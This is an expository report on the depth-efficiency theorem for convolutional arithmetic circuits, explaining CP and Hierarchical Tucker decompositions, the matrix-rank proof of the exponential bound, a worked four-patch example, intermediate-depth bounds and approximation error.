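# Depth efficiency in convolutional arithmetic circuits, and the tensor-network methods used to prove it

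## How a convolutional network can be written as a tensor

A convolutional arithmetic circuit (ConvAC) is a neural network that computes its outputs using only addition and multiplication. It has the same layout as an ordinary convolutional network, which sets negative values to zero (the ReLU activation) and then keeps the largest or the average value in each small window (pooling). A ConvAC instead leaves the values unchanged and multiplies together those in each window. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua introduced the architecture in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) and presented it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2016. Their purpose was mainly theoretical. Because a ConvAC only adds and multiplies, a single tensor (a large array of numbers) determines everything it computes, and mathematicians already know a good deal about tensors.

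A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of values, or channels, that a layer holds at each position. Practitioners have repeatedly found that deeper networks do better than shallower ones with the same number of units. A single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it is wide enough, so the usual conjecture is that depth helps by letting a network represent functions with fewer units. Images and texts consist of parts that themselves consist of parts. A deep network can compute a small pattern once and use it in many larger ones, whereas a shallow network may need a separate unit for every large pattern. The formal version of this conjecture is called depth efficiency, which means that a deep network of polynomial size (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs)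 computes a function that a shallower network can match only at super-polynomial size.

Proofs of depth efficiency are older than deep learning. For Boolean circuits, which alternate layers of AND and OR gates, the classic result from the 1980s is that for every depth k, some functions can be computed by a polynomial-size circuit of depth k but require exponential size at depth k−1. In 2011, Delalleau and Bengio proved a depth separation for two families of sum-product networks, which alternate layers of weighted sums and products. In 2015, Eldan and Shamir showed that some functions need only moderate width in a ReLU network of depth 3 but exponential width at depth 2.

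Cohen and colleagues saw two gaps in this literature. First, none of the results covered convolutional networks, whose units connect only to a small neighbourhood in the layer below (locality), use the same weights at every position (sharing), and feed into pooling steps that shrink the image. Second, the proofs showed only that some separating function exists. Such functions could be rare, with shallow networks adequate for nearly everything else a deep network computes. Closing this gap requires proving complete depth efficiency, which means that the separation holds for all weight settings of the deep network except a set of measure zero.

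### Tensors, ranks and matricization

In this report, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. The number of indices is the tensor's order, each index is called a mode, and the number of values an index can take is the dimension of that mode. A vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. An order-3 tensor with dimension 2 in each mode has 2³ = 8 entries, and an order-20 tensor with dimension 2 in each mode has more than a million.

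The tensor product, written ⊗, builds large tensors out of small ones by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other:

$$(\mathcal{A}\otimes\mathcal{B})_{d_1\ldots d_{P+Q}}=\mathcal{A}_{d_1\ldots d_P}\cdot\mathcal{B}_{d_{P+1}\ldots d_{P+Q}}.$$

For u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 4), the product u ⊗ v is the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Taking the product of this matrix with w = (5, 1) gives an order-3 tensor whose entry at position (2, 1, 1) is 2 · 3 · 5 = 30. A tensor formed this way from non-zero vectors has rank 1.

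Every tensor is a sum of rank-1 tensors. Such a sum is called a CP decomposition (short for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC), and the smallest number of terms needed is the tensor's CP rank. For matrices, this is the ordinary rank. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix has rank 2 because it equals e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and no single product of two vectors equals it. The CP rank of a tensor of order 3 or higher can exceed its dimensions. A 10×10 matrix has rank at most 10, but almost every 10×10×10 tensor of complex numbers has CP rank 36, by a formula given in the review *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025).

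"Almost every" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, that is, no volume in the space that contains them. For example, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) has length 1 but area 0, so it has measure zero in the plane, and a point drawn from a continuous distribution over the plane lands on it with probability zero. Square matrices of deficient rank also have measure zero among all matrices of the same size, because the determinant is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), for instance, has rank 1, but changing the 4 to 4.001 makes the determinant 0.001 and the rank 2.

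Finding a smallest CP decomposition is NP-hard in general, while the rank of a matrix is easy to compute, so it is useful to rearrange a tensor as a matrix. This operation, called matricization, requires a partition of the modes into two groups, the first indexing the rows and the second the columns. For example, a tensor of order 4 and dimension 2 has 16 entries, which can be arranged in a 4×4 matrix. If modes 1 and 2 index the rows and modes 3 and 4 the columns (the left–right partition), the entry at position (1, 1, 2, 2) lands in row 1, column 4. If modes 1 and 3 index the rows and modes 2 and 4 the columns (the interleaved partition), it lands in row 2, column 2. Both matrices contain the same numbers, but their ranks can differ greatly. Each rank measures how strongly the function represented by the tensor couples the two groups of inputs.

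### The circuit, layer by layer

The input to a ConvAC is a list of N vectors x₁, …, x_N. For an image, each vector holds the pixel values of one patch.

The circuit first applies M representation functions f₁, …, f_M to each of the N patches. These functions may be Gaussian bumps, each centred on a typical patch, or ordinary neurons, which apply an activation such as ReLU to a weighted sum of the pixels. This gives a table of N · M numbers, and the rest of the computation uses no other information about the image.

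The next layer is a 1×1 convolution. For each channel, the circuit computes a weighted sum of the M numbers at each position i, such as a₁f₁(xᵢ) + … + a_M f_M(xᵢ). The convolution is called "1×1" because each sum covers a single position. The weights may be the same at every position, as in a true convolution, or differ between positions, as in a locally connected layer. The circuit does not apply an activation function to the sums.

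The circuit then pools by multiplying the values at neighbouring positions within each channel. The pooling windows do not overlap, so windows of two positions halve the number of positions. Convolution and pooling alternate until one position remains. The output layer then computes a score for each of the Y classes as a weighted sum of the channels, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

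Long products easily overflow or underflow on a computer, so implementations use logarithms, which turn products into sums and weighted sums into logarithms of sums of exponentials. Written this way, the circuit is a SimNet, an architecture from the same group. Cohen and colleagues report that SimNets matched the convolutional networks of the time on several image benchmarks and beat them when computing resources were limited. But networks with ReLU and max or average pooling are far more common, and Borsoi and colleagues caution that results about sum-product architectures may not apply to them.

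Multiplying out brackets shows what kind of function the circuit computes. With two patches, two representation functions and one channel, pooling yields

$$\big(a_1f_1(\mathbf{x}_1)+a_2f_2(\mathbf{x}_1)\big)\big(b_1f_1(\mathbf{x}_2)+b_2f_2(\mathbf{x}_2)\big),$$

which expands into four products: f₁(x₁)f₁(x₂) with coefficient a₁b₁, f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂) with coefficient a₁b₂, and so on. Each product contains exactly one representation function per patch. Later layers add such expressions together and multiply expressions that belong to different patches. Because the windows never overlap, no patch meets itself in a product. After the last layer every term therefore contains one factor for each of the N patches, with M choices for each factor, which makes M^N possible products. With X for the whole list of patches, the score of class y is a weighted sum of these products:

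$$h_y(X)=\sum_{d_1=1}^{M}\cdots\sum_{d_N=1}^{M}\mathcal{A}^y_{d_1\ldots d_N}\;f_{d_1}(\mathbf{x}_1)\,f_{d_2}(\mathbf{x}_2)\cdots f_{d_N}(\mathbf{x}_N).$$

The weights of this sum form the coefficient tensor 𝒜ʸ, with N indices of M values each. Depth, width and pooling windows affect the function only through this tensor. If the representation functions are linearly independent, the M^N products are too, so two circuits compute the same function exactly when their coefficient tensors are equal. *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) describes how to read the tensor off the circuit one entry at a time. Replacing the representation values of each patch with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere makes the circuit output the tensor entry at the positions of the 1s.

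The form of the sum is hardly a restriction, because sums of products of one-patch functions can approximate any square-integrable function of N patches if M can grow without limit. For a finite M, Cohen and colleagues argue from the statistics of natural images that about 100 functions are enough. They cite a 2012 finding by Zoran and Weiss that a mixture of 64 Gaussians describes small image patches about as well as larger mixtures do. If every patch lies close to one of M templates, and the templates alone determine the class of the image, then using M functions that each pick out one template loses no information needed to classify the image. Cohen and colleagues concede that real patches satisfy this only roughly. The algebra that follows holds for any M.

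The main obstacle is the size of the coefficient tensor. *On Expressiveness and Optimization in Deep Learning* (Cohen, 2018) gives the example of a 100-by-100 image with 256 functions per pixel. The tensor then has order 10,000 and 256^10,000 entries, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No computer can store such a tensor, let alone learn its entries separately. A network of workable size can represent only those tensors that some compact formula generates.

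The same is true of large matrices, on a smaller scale. Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions*, give the example of a matrix with a million rows and columns, whose 10¹² entries are too many for a personal computer. If its rank is at most 5, it is the product of a 10⁶×5 matrix and a 5×10⁶ matrix, so 10⁷ numbers describe it completely. Matrices have essentially one such compression, but higher-order tensors have many, and each corresponds to a different network.

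### Shallow and deep circuits as decompositions

The shallowest ConvAC has one hidden layer. After a 1×1 convolution with Z channels, it multiplies all N positions together at once (global pooling) and takes a weighted sum of the Z results. Write **a**^{z,i} for the weights of channel z at patch i, and a_z^y for the output weight from channel z to class y. The score is then

$$h_y(X)=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a^y_z\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{d=1}^{M}a^{z,i}_d f_d(\mathbf{x}_i)\Big).$$

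Expanding the product for one channel gives f_{d₁}(x₁)⋯f_{d_N}(x_N) the coefficient a^{z,1}_{d₁}⋯a^{z,N}_{d_N}, which is an entry of a rank-1 tensor. The whole coefficient tensor is a sum of Z such tensors:

$$\mathcal{A}^y=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a^y_z\cdot\mathbf{a}^{z,1}\otimes\cdots\otimes\mathbf{a}^{z,N}.$$

This is a CP decomposition with one term per hidden channel. For a single output, the smallest width at which a shallow circuit can compute a function exactly is therefore the CP rank of the function's coefficient tensor. *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits* (2021) describes the equivalent result in complexity theory, where decompositions of a tensor into rank-1 terms correspond to depth-3 circuits that sum products of linear forms. The shallow circuit has NMZ + ZY parameters. With Z = M^N channels it can produce any coefficient tensor, but at that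 width it saves no parameters over listing the tensor's entries directly.

The deep ConvAC pools in pairs. Assume that N is a power of 2 and that the patches lie in a row. Each of L = log₂ N hidden layers consists of a 1×1 convolution and a pooling step over windows of two, until a single position remains. In terms of tensors, the first layer joins vectors into matrices, the second joins matrices into order-4 tensors, and each further layer doubles the order again:

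$$\phi^{1,j,\gamma}=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r_0}a^{1,j,\gamma}_\alpha\,\mathbf{a}^{0,2j-1,\alpha}\otimes\mathbf{a}^{0,2j,\alpha}$$

$$\phi^{l,j,\gamma}=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r_{l-1}}a^{l,j,\gamma}_\alpha\,\phi^{l-1,2j-1,\alpha}\otimes\phi^{l-1,2j,\alpha}\qquad(l=2,\ldots,L-1)$$

$$\mathcal{A}^y=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r_{L-1}}a^{L,y}_\alpha\,\phi^{L-1,1,\alpha}\otimes\phi^{L-1,2,\alpha}$$

In the superscripts, l is the level, j the position within the level and γ the channel; r_l is the number of channels in layer l. Every ⊗ is a pooling step, and every sum over α is a 1×1 convolution or, in the last line, the output layer. The formulas are a form of the Hierarchical Tucker (HT) decomposition, which Hackbusch and Kühn introduced in 2009 for numerical work with high-order tensors. The general HT decomposition also multiplies values from different channels, whereas the ConvAC multiplies only within a channel,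 as ordinary pooling does. Cohen and colleagues note that their theory covers the general version as well.

This decomposition follows a binary tree in which the leaves are patches and each branching point is a pooling window. Other trees give other networks; for example, pooling over windows of 2×2 patches in a square image corresponds to a tree with four branches at each point, and the network has log₄ N layers.

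With r channels in every hidden layer, the deep circuit has NMr + (N−2)r² + Yr parameters. For 1,024 patches, 100 representation functions, 100 channels and 10 classes, it has about 20.5 million. A shallow circuit with 100 channels has about 10.2 million. Each coefficient tensor has 10^2048 entries, far more than either circuit has parameters.

A deep circuit with Z channels in every layer can compute the same function as a shallow circuit with Z channels, using roughly NZ² additional parameters. Each channel in the intermediate layers copies the channel with the same number in the layer below. The pooling steps then multiply all N values of channel z together in stages, where the shallow circuit multiplies them at once, and the output layer adds up the same Z products. Cohen and colleagues proved that almost every deep circuit has a coefficient tensor whose CP rank is exponential in N, so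 a shallow circuit would need exponentially many channels to compute the same function.

### A circuit for four patches

The smallest case in which pairwise pooling and global pooling differ has four patches. Let N = 4 and M = 2, and consider the function

$$h=\big(f_1(\mathbf{x}_1)f_1(\mathbf{x}_2)+f_2(\mathbf{x}_1)f_2(\mathbf{x}_2)\big)\cdot\big(f_1(\mathbf{x}_3)f_1(\mathbf{x}_4)+f_2(\mathbf{x}_3)f_2(\mathbf{x}_4)\big).$$

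Suppose f₁ equals 1 on dark patches and 0 on light ones, and f₂ does the reverse. Then h equals 1 if the first two patches match in brightness and the last two also match, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the brackets leaves four of the 16 possible products, so the coefficient tensor has a 1 at the four positions where d₁ = d₂ and d₃ = d₄, namely (1,1,1,1), (1,1,2,2), (2,2,1,1) and (2,2,2,2), and a 0 everywhere else.

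A deep ConvAC with two hidden layers computes h. The first convolution has two channels, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it passes on f₁ and f₂. Pooling multiplies each channel's values within each pair of patches. The second convolution has one channel with weights (1, 1), which adds the two products for each pair, and the last pooling step multiplies the two sums. The output weight is 1. The table below traces the computation for patches on which (f₁, f₂) takes the values (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 5).

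| Step | Patches 1 and 2 | Patches 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation functions | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | (2, 0) and (1, 5) |
| First convolution, two channels | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | (2, 0) and (1, 5) |
| Pooling within each pair | (1·3, 2·1) = (3, 2) | (2·1, 0·5) = (2, 0) |
| Second convolution, one channel | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Pooling across the pairs, output | 5 · 2 = 10 | |

In the notation of the HT decomposition, r₀ = 2 and r₁ = 1. The circuit has 21 weights (16 in the first convolution, 4 in the second and 1 at the output), more than the 16 entries of the tensor it encodes. The circuit has fewer weights than the tensor has entries only when there are more patches. With 16 patches, a circuit with two channels in every layer has 122 weights, while the tensor has 65,536 entries.

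### What weight sharing costs

The formulas so far allow different weights at every position. A true convolution uses the same weights at every position, which reduces the parameter count of the deep circuit with 1,024 patches from 20.5 million to 101,000. Sharing weights also narrows the set of functions that the circuit can compute, and how much it narrows depends heavily on depth.

In a shallow circuit, sharing makes the vectors **a**^{z,1}, …, **a**^{z,N} identical, and the coefficient tensor becomes

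$$\mathcal{A}^y=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a^y_z\cdot\underbrace{\mathbf{a}^z\otimes\cdots\otimes\mathbf{a}^z}_{N\text{ times}}.$$

Such a tensor is symmetric, meaning that its entries stay the same under any reordering of the indices. Shuffling an image's patches therefore leaves every score unchanged. However wide the network is, it cannot compute even the function f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂) of two patches, because that function's coefficient matrix has a 1 in the upper right corner and a 0 in the lower left.

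A deep circuit with shared weights does not have this limit. For example, the four-patch circuit, which computes h, uses the same weights at every position. Let p be a dark patch and q a light one. The circuit outputs 1 for the sequence p, p, q, q, because both pairs match, and 0 for p, q, p, q. The two sequences differ only in the order of their patches, so no shallow circuit with shared weights can compute h, however wide it is.

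With shared weights and 1×1 convolutions, the two tensors combined in a pooling window come from identical formulas, so exchanging them does not change the result. The four-patch circuit therefore gives p, p, q, q and q, q, p, p the same score. Exchanging the two halves of every window, at all levels, reverses the whole sequence, so a shared circuit of this design always gives a row of patches and its reversal the same score. The score can depend on which patches share a window at each level, but not on which of them comes first. This is somewhat weaker than Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that a deep circuit with sharing can model location, which they offer as one reason why convolution and depth work well together.

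### Drawing tensors as networks

Physicists and numerical analysts draw decompositions of this kind as tensor networks, graphs whose nodes are small tensors. *Tensor network complexity of multilinear maps* (2017) traces these diagrams back to the 19th-century invariant theory of Cayley, Clifford and Sylvester. Each node has one edge, or leg, for each index of its tensor, so a vector has one leg, a matrix has two, and a tensor of order N has N. An edge between two nodes stands for a shared index that is summed over, and carrying out the sum is called a contraction. An edge with a loose end stands for an index of the tensor that the whole network represents. The bond dimension of an edge is the number of values its index can take. For example, the product of a matrix M and a vector v is a two-legged node joined to a one-legged node. The joined edge stands for the sum over k in Σₖ M_{dk}v_k,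 and the one loose leg, for the index d, shows that the result is a vector.

*Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) translates ConvACs into tensor-network diagrams. Each 1×1 convolution becomes a set of two-legged nodes, one weight matrix per position. Each pooling window becomes a node whose tensor is 1 where all its indices are equal and 0 elsewhere, so each channel is multiplied only by the same channel at other positions in the window. A shallow circuit is a star, with N weight matrices around a single pooling node of N + 1 legs. A deep circuit is a tree of three-legged pooling nodes with weight matrices on the edges between them. The bond dimensions are the numbers of channels in the layers, so the network's width appears as a number on each edge. Physicists use bond dimensions to bound the entanglement between two groups of particles.

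For the four-patch circuit, the drawing has four open legs of dimension 2 at the bottom, one for each patch. Each leg connects to a 2×2 identity matrix, which represents the first convolution. Two pooling nodes join these matrices in pairs, and each pooling node connects upward to a 1×2 matrix with entries (1, 1), which represents the second convolution. An edge of bond dimension 1 runs from each 1×2 matrix to the top pooling node, which connects to the output.

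Later work extends the correspondence beyond convolutional networks. *What Is the Relationship Between Tensor Factorizations and Circuits* (Loconte et al., 2025) connects tensor factorizations with circuits in general and uses the connection to construct new probabilistic models. *From Tensor Networks to Tractable Circuits, and Back* (Quist, Farreras et al., 2026) proves that certain classes of tensor networks are equivalent to classes of circuits that computer scientists had studied separately as compact representations of functions of Boolean variables.

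## The 2016 theorem on deep and shallow circuits

Take a deep ConvAC that pools in pairs, with N patches, M representation functions and r₀ channels in its first hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues proved that for all settings of its weights, except a set of measure zero, the coefficient tensor of every output satisfies

$$\text{CP rank}(\mathcal{A}^y)\;\ge\;r^{N/2},\qquad r=\min(r_0,M).$$

A shallow circuit needs as many channels as the CP rank to compute the same output, so it needs at least r^(N/2) channels. This number grows exponentially with N, while the deep circuit's parameter count grows only linearly. Deep ConvACs therefore have complete depth efficiency relative to shallow ones.

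For an image of 64 patches, with M = 100, 100 channels in every hidden layer and 10 classes, the deep circuit has about 1.3 million parameters. The shallow circuit needs at least 100³² = 10⁶⁴ channels, each with its own 6,400 weights.

The same bound holds if the deep circuit shares its weights across positions, even if the shallow circuit does not. Sharing cuts the deep circuit's parameters in this example to 61,000. The shared case needs its own proof because settings with shared weights have measure zero among all settings, so a statement about almost all settings could be false for every setting with shared weights.

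"Almost all" here refers to the weights of the deep circuit, not to all functions of 64 patches. A coefficient tensor in this example has 10¹²⁸ entries, and the tensors that a circuit with 1.3 million parameters can produce have measure zero among all tensors of that size. Most functions are therefore out of reach for both kinds of circuit. The theorem concerns the functions that the deep circuit can compute, and a shallow circuit of similar size can compute almost none of them.

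### From CP rank to matrix rank

Cohen and colleagues bounded the CP rank from below by the rank of a matrix. They used the interleaved partition, which assigns odd-numbered modes to the rows and even-numbered modes to the columns. The resulting matrix, [𝒜], is M^(N/2) by M^(N/2).

A rank-1 tensor always becomes a rank-1 matrix. Its entry at position (d₁, …, d_N) is a product of N numbers, one from each vector. The factors with odd indices multiply to a number that depends only on the row, and the factors with even indices multiply to a number that depends only on the column. The matrix is therefore the product of one column vector and one row vector. Since the rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, a CP decomposition with Z terms gives a matrix of rank at most Z. This holds for the smallest decomposition too, so

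$$\operatorname{rank}[\mathcal{A}]\;\le\;\text{CP rank}(\mathcal{A}).$$

A shallow circuit with Z channels thus cannot produce a matrix of rank above Z, whatever its weights. The theorem follows if the deep circuit's matrix almost always has rank at least r^(N/2).

### Induction over the levels

The deep circuit builds its tensor with tensor products and weighted sums. The matrix counterpart of the tensor product is the Kronecker product, written ⊙. To form A ⊙ B, replace each entry a_ij of A with the block a_ij B. For tensors of even order,

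$$[\mathcal{A}\otimes\mathcal{B}]=[\mathcal{A}]\odot[\mathcal{B}],\qquad \operatorname{rank}(A\odot B)=\operatorname{rank}(A)\cdot\operatorname{rank}(B).$$

The rule for ranks follows from singular values. These non-negative numbers measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of them that are non-zero. Multiplying each singular value of A by each singular value of B gives the singular values of A ⊙ B. If A has three non-zero singular values and B has four, A ⊙ B has twelve.

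The induction starts at the first pooling step, which joins two neighbouring patches. The tensor for such a pair is already a matrix, and it has the form

$$\phi^{1,j,\gamma}=A\,D\,B^{\top}.$$

The columns of A are the r₀ weight vectors of the odd-numbered patch, the columns of B are those of its even-numbered neighbour, and D is a diagonal matrix of the next convolution's weights. A and B each have M rows and r₀ columns, so the product has rank at most r = min(r₀, M).

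The rank is exactly r for almost all weights. The determinant of the top-left r×r block is a polynomial in the weights, so it is non-zero almost everywhere if at least one setting of the weights makes it non-zero. When A, B and D have ones on their main diagonals and zeros everywhere else, the block is the identity matrix, which has determinant 1. This setting has A = B, so the argument also covers circuits with shared weights.

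At each higher level, the recursive formula of the deep circuit becomes

$$[\phi^{l,j,\gamma}]=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r_{l-1}}a^{l,j,\gamma}_\alpha\,[\phi^{l-1,2j-1,\alpha}]\odot[\phi^{l-1,2j,\alpha}].$$

Suppose the matrices from level l−1 almost always have rank at least R. Each Kronecker product in the sum then has rank at least R². But the terms can cancel, so the sum might have a lower rank than they do.

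A small example shows why a weighted sum of matrices almost never loses rank. The identity matrix and the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2 both have rank 2. With weights x₁ and x₂, their sum has determinant (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), so it loses rank only on two lines in the plane of possible weights.

The general argument is the same. For any fixed lower-level weights, the first term has a square block, as large as the term's rank, whose determinant is not zero. In the whole sum, the determinant of that block is a polynomial in the weights a_α. This polynomial is not zero everywhere, because giving the first term weight 1 and all others weight 0 leaves only the first term. So for almost every choice of the a_α, the sum has at least the rank of its first term. Fubini's theorem, which obtains a volume by adding up its slices, extends this conclusion from each fixed choice of lower-level weights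 to all weights together.

The guaranteed rank is therefore r after the first pooling step and squares at each later level, giving r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on. After L = log₂ N levels it is r^(N/2), which completes the proof.

The bound depends on the number of representation functions, M, and on the width of only the first hidden layer, r₀, so it holds even for a circuit with a single channel in each later layer. If r₀ ≤ M, the bound is also exact. After the first pooling step, all channels for a given pair of patches are weighted sums of the same r₀ rank-1 matrices. Multiplying out the N/2 pairs gives at most r₀^(N/2) rank-1 tensors, so a shallow circuit with that many channels can always reproduce the deep one, however many channels the later layers have.

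If r₀ ≥ M, the matrix [𝒜] almost always has full rank, M^(N/2). The method cannot prove a larger bound because the matrix has only M^(N/2) rows. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, recall that M^(N/2) is also a lower bound on the CP rank of almost every tensor of this size, including those with no compact formula. By this measure, a deep circuit with a million parameters is as hard for shallow circuits to represent as a tensor whose entries are all independent.

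### The theorem in the four-patch circuit

The four-patch circuit has N = 4 and M = r₀ = 2, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 2² = 4 channels. Under the interleaved partition, its coefficient tensor becomes

$$[\mathcal{A}]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank 4, so a shallow circuit needs at least four channels. Four are enough, because multiplying out the function h gave four products. The shallow circuit then has 36 weights, compared with 21 in the deep one.

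Under the left–right partition, the four ones are in the corners of the matrix, so its rank is 1, which gives no useful bound. The interleaved partition works because it separates the two patches in every pair that the first pooling step joins.

In a circuit this small, the exceptional weight settings can be written down in full. Let A₁, …, A₄ be the 2×2 matrices of first-layer weights at the four patches. Let (a, b) and (c, d) be the second-layer weights for the two pairs, and let w be the output weight. Then

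$$\det[\mathcal{A}]=w^4\big(abcd\cdot\det A_1\det A_2\det A_3\det A_4\big)^2.$$

Fewer than four shallow channels suffice exactly when this polynomial is zero, that is, when one of the five weights a, b, c, d and w is zero or one of the four matrices is singular. For example, if b = 0 and the rest are in general position, the first pair contributes one product instead of two, and two channels are enough. These exceptions form surfaces with zero volume in the 21-dimensional space of weights. With shared weights the polynomial becomes w⁴a⁴b⁴(det A)⁸, which is also not identically zero.

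Extended to 64 patches, the function outputs 1 if the two patches in each of the 32 neighbouring pairs match in brightness, and 0 otherwise. A deep circuit with two channels in the first layer and one in every later layer computes it with 351 weights, by checking each pair once and multiplying the results. The shallow circuit needs 2³² channels, or about 4.3 billion, because it must have a separate channel for every combination of dark and light pairs.

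### Circuits of intermediate depth

Cohen and colleagues also compared circuits with depths between the shallow circuit's one hidden layer and the deep circuit's log₂ N. These intermediate circuits pool in pairs in every hidden layer except the last, which multiplies all the remaining positions together. With 64 patches and three hidden layers, for example, the circuit pools in pairs twice, and the last layer multiplies the remaining 16 positions.

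Suppose the deeper circuit has L₁ hidden layers and the shallower one has L₂. Let r now be the smallest number of channels in the representation layer and the first L₂ hidden layers of the deeper circuit. For almost all weights of the deeper circuit, the shallower one can compute the same function only if the width of its last hidden layer is at least

$$r^{2^{L-L_2}}=r^{N/2^{L_2}},\qquad L=\log_2N.$$

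Setting L₂ = 1 gives back the exponent N/2. Again the deeper circuit may share its weights while the shallower one does not.

The proof reduces this case to the earlier one by merging modes. Until its last pooling step, the shallower circuit treats the patches in separate groups of 2^(L₂−1). Merging the modes of each group into one long mode turns the shallower circuit's tensor into an ordinary CP sum, with one term for each channel in its last hidden layer. As before, the rank of the merged tensor's matrix is a lower bound on the number of terms, and the same induction shows that the deeper circuit's matrix almost always has high rank. The narrowest of the first L₂ layers enters the bound because it limits how many different patterns can pass from within a group to the layers above.

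The table gives the bound for 64 patches, where the deepest circuit has six hidden layers.

| Hidden layers in the shallower circuit | Positions in its last pooling window | Minimum width of its last hidden layer, r = 2 | Minimum width, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 32 | 65,536 | 10³² |
| 1 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | 10⁶⁴ |

Each further layer removed squares the required width, so the width grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers removed. A five-layer circuit is still practical. With 100 channels in its first four layers and 10,000 in the last, it has 5.3 million parameters, about four times as many as the six-layer circuit, and it can reproduce that circuit exactly by the same argument that made the earlier bound exact. In a four-layer circuit, the last layer must have 100 million channels.

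The bound depends on the depth of the shallower circuit, not on how much deeper the other one is, so a circuit with two hidden layers can produce functions that need r^(N/2) channels in a circuit with one. Cohen and colleagues emphasize that when a circuit has far fewer than log₂ N layers, removing even one exponentially increases the number of channels needed to produce the same functions. They take this as support for building networks as deep as possible and for pooling over small windows, because large windows shrink the image quickly and leave room for few layers. The argument covers what a circuit can represent, not whether a particular task needs such functions.

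Similar bounds hold for other decompositions. Borsoi and colleagues state that, for both HT decompositions and tensor trains, almost all tensors with ranks bounded by r have a CP rank of at least r^(N/2). A tensor train connects the small tensors in a chain instead of a branching tree. *Tucker Decomposition Network* (Liu, Pan and Ng, 2019) proves a bound of J^(N/2) for networks based on the Tucker decomposition, which compresses each mode to J values and combines them through one central tensor. That tensor has J^N entries, so the Tucker network is also exponentially large, and the bound does not make it an efficient alternative to a shallow circuit.

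### Computing the function approximately

A network rarely needs to compute a function exactly, so a bound on exact computation would matter little if a small shallow circuit could come as close as desired. With CP rank this is a real possibility, because a tensor can be the limit of tensors of lower rank. With e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), the tensor

$$\mathcal{W}=\mathbf{e}_1\otimes\mathbf{e}_1\otimes\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{e}_1\otimes\mathbf{e}_2\otimes\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2\otimes\mathbf{e}_1\otimes\mathbf{e}_1$$

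has CP rank 3. Yet for small t the difference

$$\tfrac1t\big[(\mathbf{e}_1+t\mathbf{e}_2)\otimes(\mathbf{e}_1+t\mathbf{e}_2)\otimes(\mathbf{e}_1+t\mathbf{e}_2)-\mathbf{e}_1\otimes\mathbf{e}_1\otimes\mathbf{e}_1\big]$$

has only two terms and comes arbitrarily close to 𝒲. A shallow circuit with two channels can thus approximate a function that it cannot compute.

Matrix rank does not behave this way. A limit of matrices of rank at most Z also has rank at most Z. Because the proof of the theorem relies on matrix rank, it rules out arbitrarily close approximation along with exact computation. The smallest possible error even has a formula. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of [𝒜]. The best approximation of rank Z keeps the Z largest and discards the rest, so every tensor ℬ with CP rank at most Z satisfies

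$$\|\mathcal{A}-\mathcal{B}\|^2\;\ge\;\sigma_{Z+1}^2+\sigma_{Z+2}^2+\cdots$$

where the left side is the sum of squared differences between the entries. If [𝒜] has rank above Z, the right side is positive.

The step from tensors to functions requires linearly independent representation functions. Two score functions can then be close in L² (meaning the integral of their squared difference over all inputs is small) only if their coefficient tensors are close. Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the deep circuit's weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one no shallow circuit with fewer than r^(N/2) channels can approximate the deep circuit's score functions arbitrarily well.

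This conclusion guarantees only that there is some minimum error, which depends on the weights and can be extremely small. The theorem therefore does not determine how many channels a shallow circuit needs for an error of one percent, for example. Two versions of the 64-patch matching function illustrate the difference. Both assume that f₁ and f₂ are orthonormal, so that squared errors of functions and of tensors are equal.

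In the original version, dark and light pairs have equal weight, so all 2³² singular values of the matrix [𝒜] equal 1. A shallow circuit with a billion channels accounts for at most 23 percent of the function's squared L² norm. The exponential bound therefore holds for this function even if a large approximation error is allowed.

Now suppose that the second convolution gives dark pairs weight 1 and light pairs weight 0.1. All 2³² singular values are still positive, exact computation still takes 4.3 billion channels, and the theorem gives the same lower bound as before. But each light pair reduces a singular value by a factor of ten, so combinations with many light pairs contribute little to the squared norm. The 529 channels for combinations with at most two light pairs (1 with none, 32 with one and 496 with two) capture 99.6 percent of it.

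Whether a small shallow circuit is good enough therefore depends on how fast the singular values fall. The random weights in the theorem also differ from a trained circuit's weights, since training can favour tensors of low effective rank, in which a few singular values dominate. If the representation functions are independent but not orthonormal, the errors of functions and tensors can differ by factors that grow exponentially with N.

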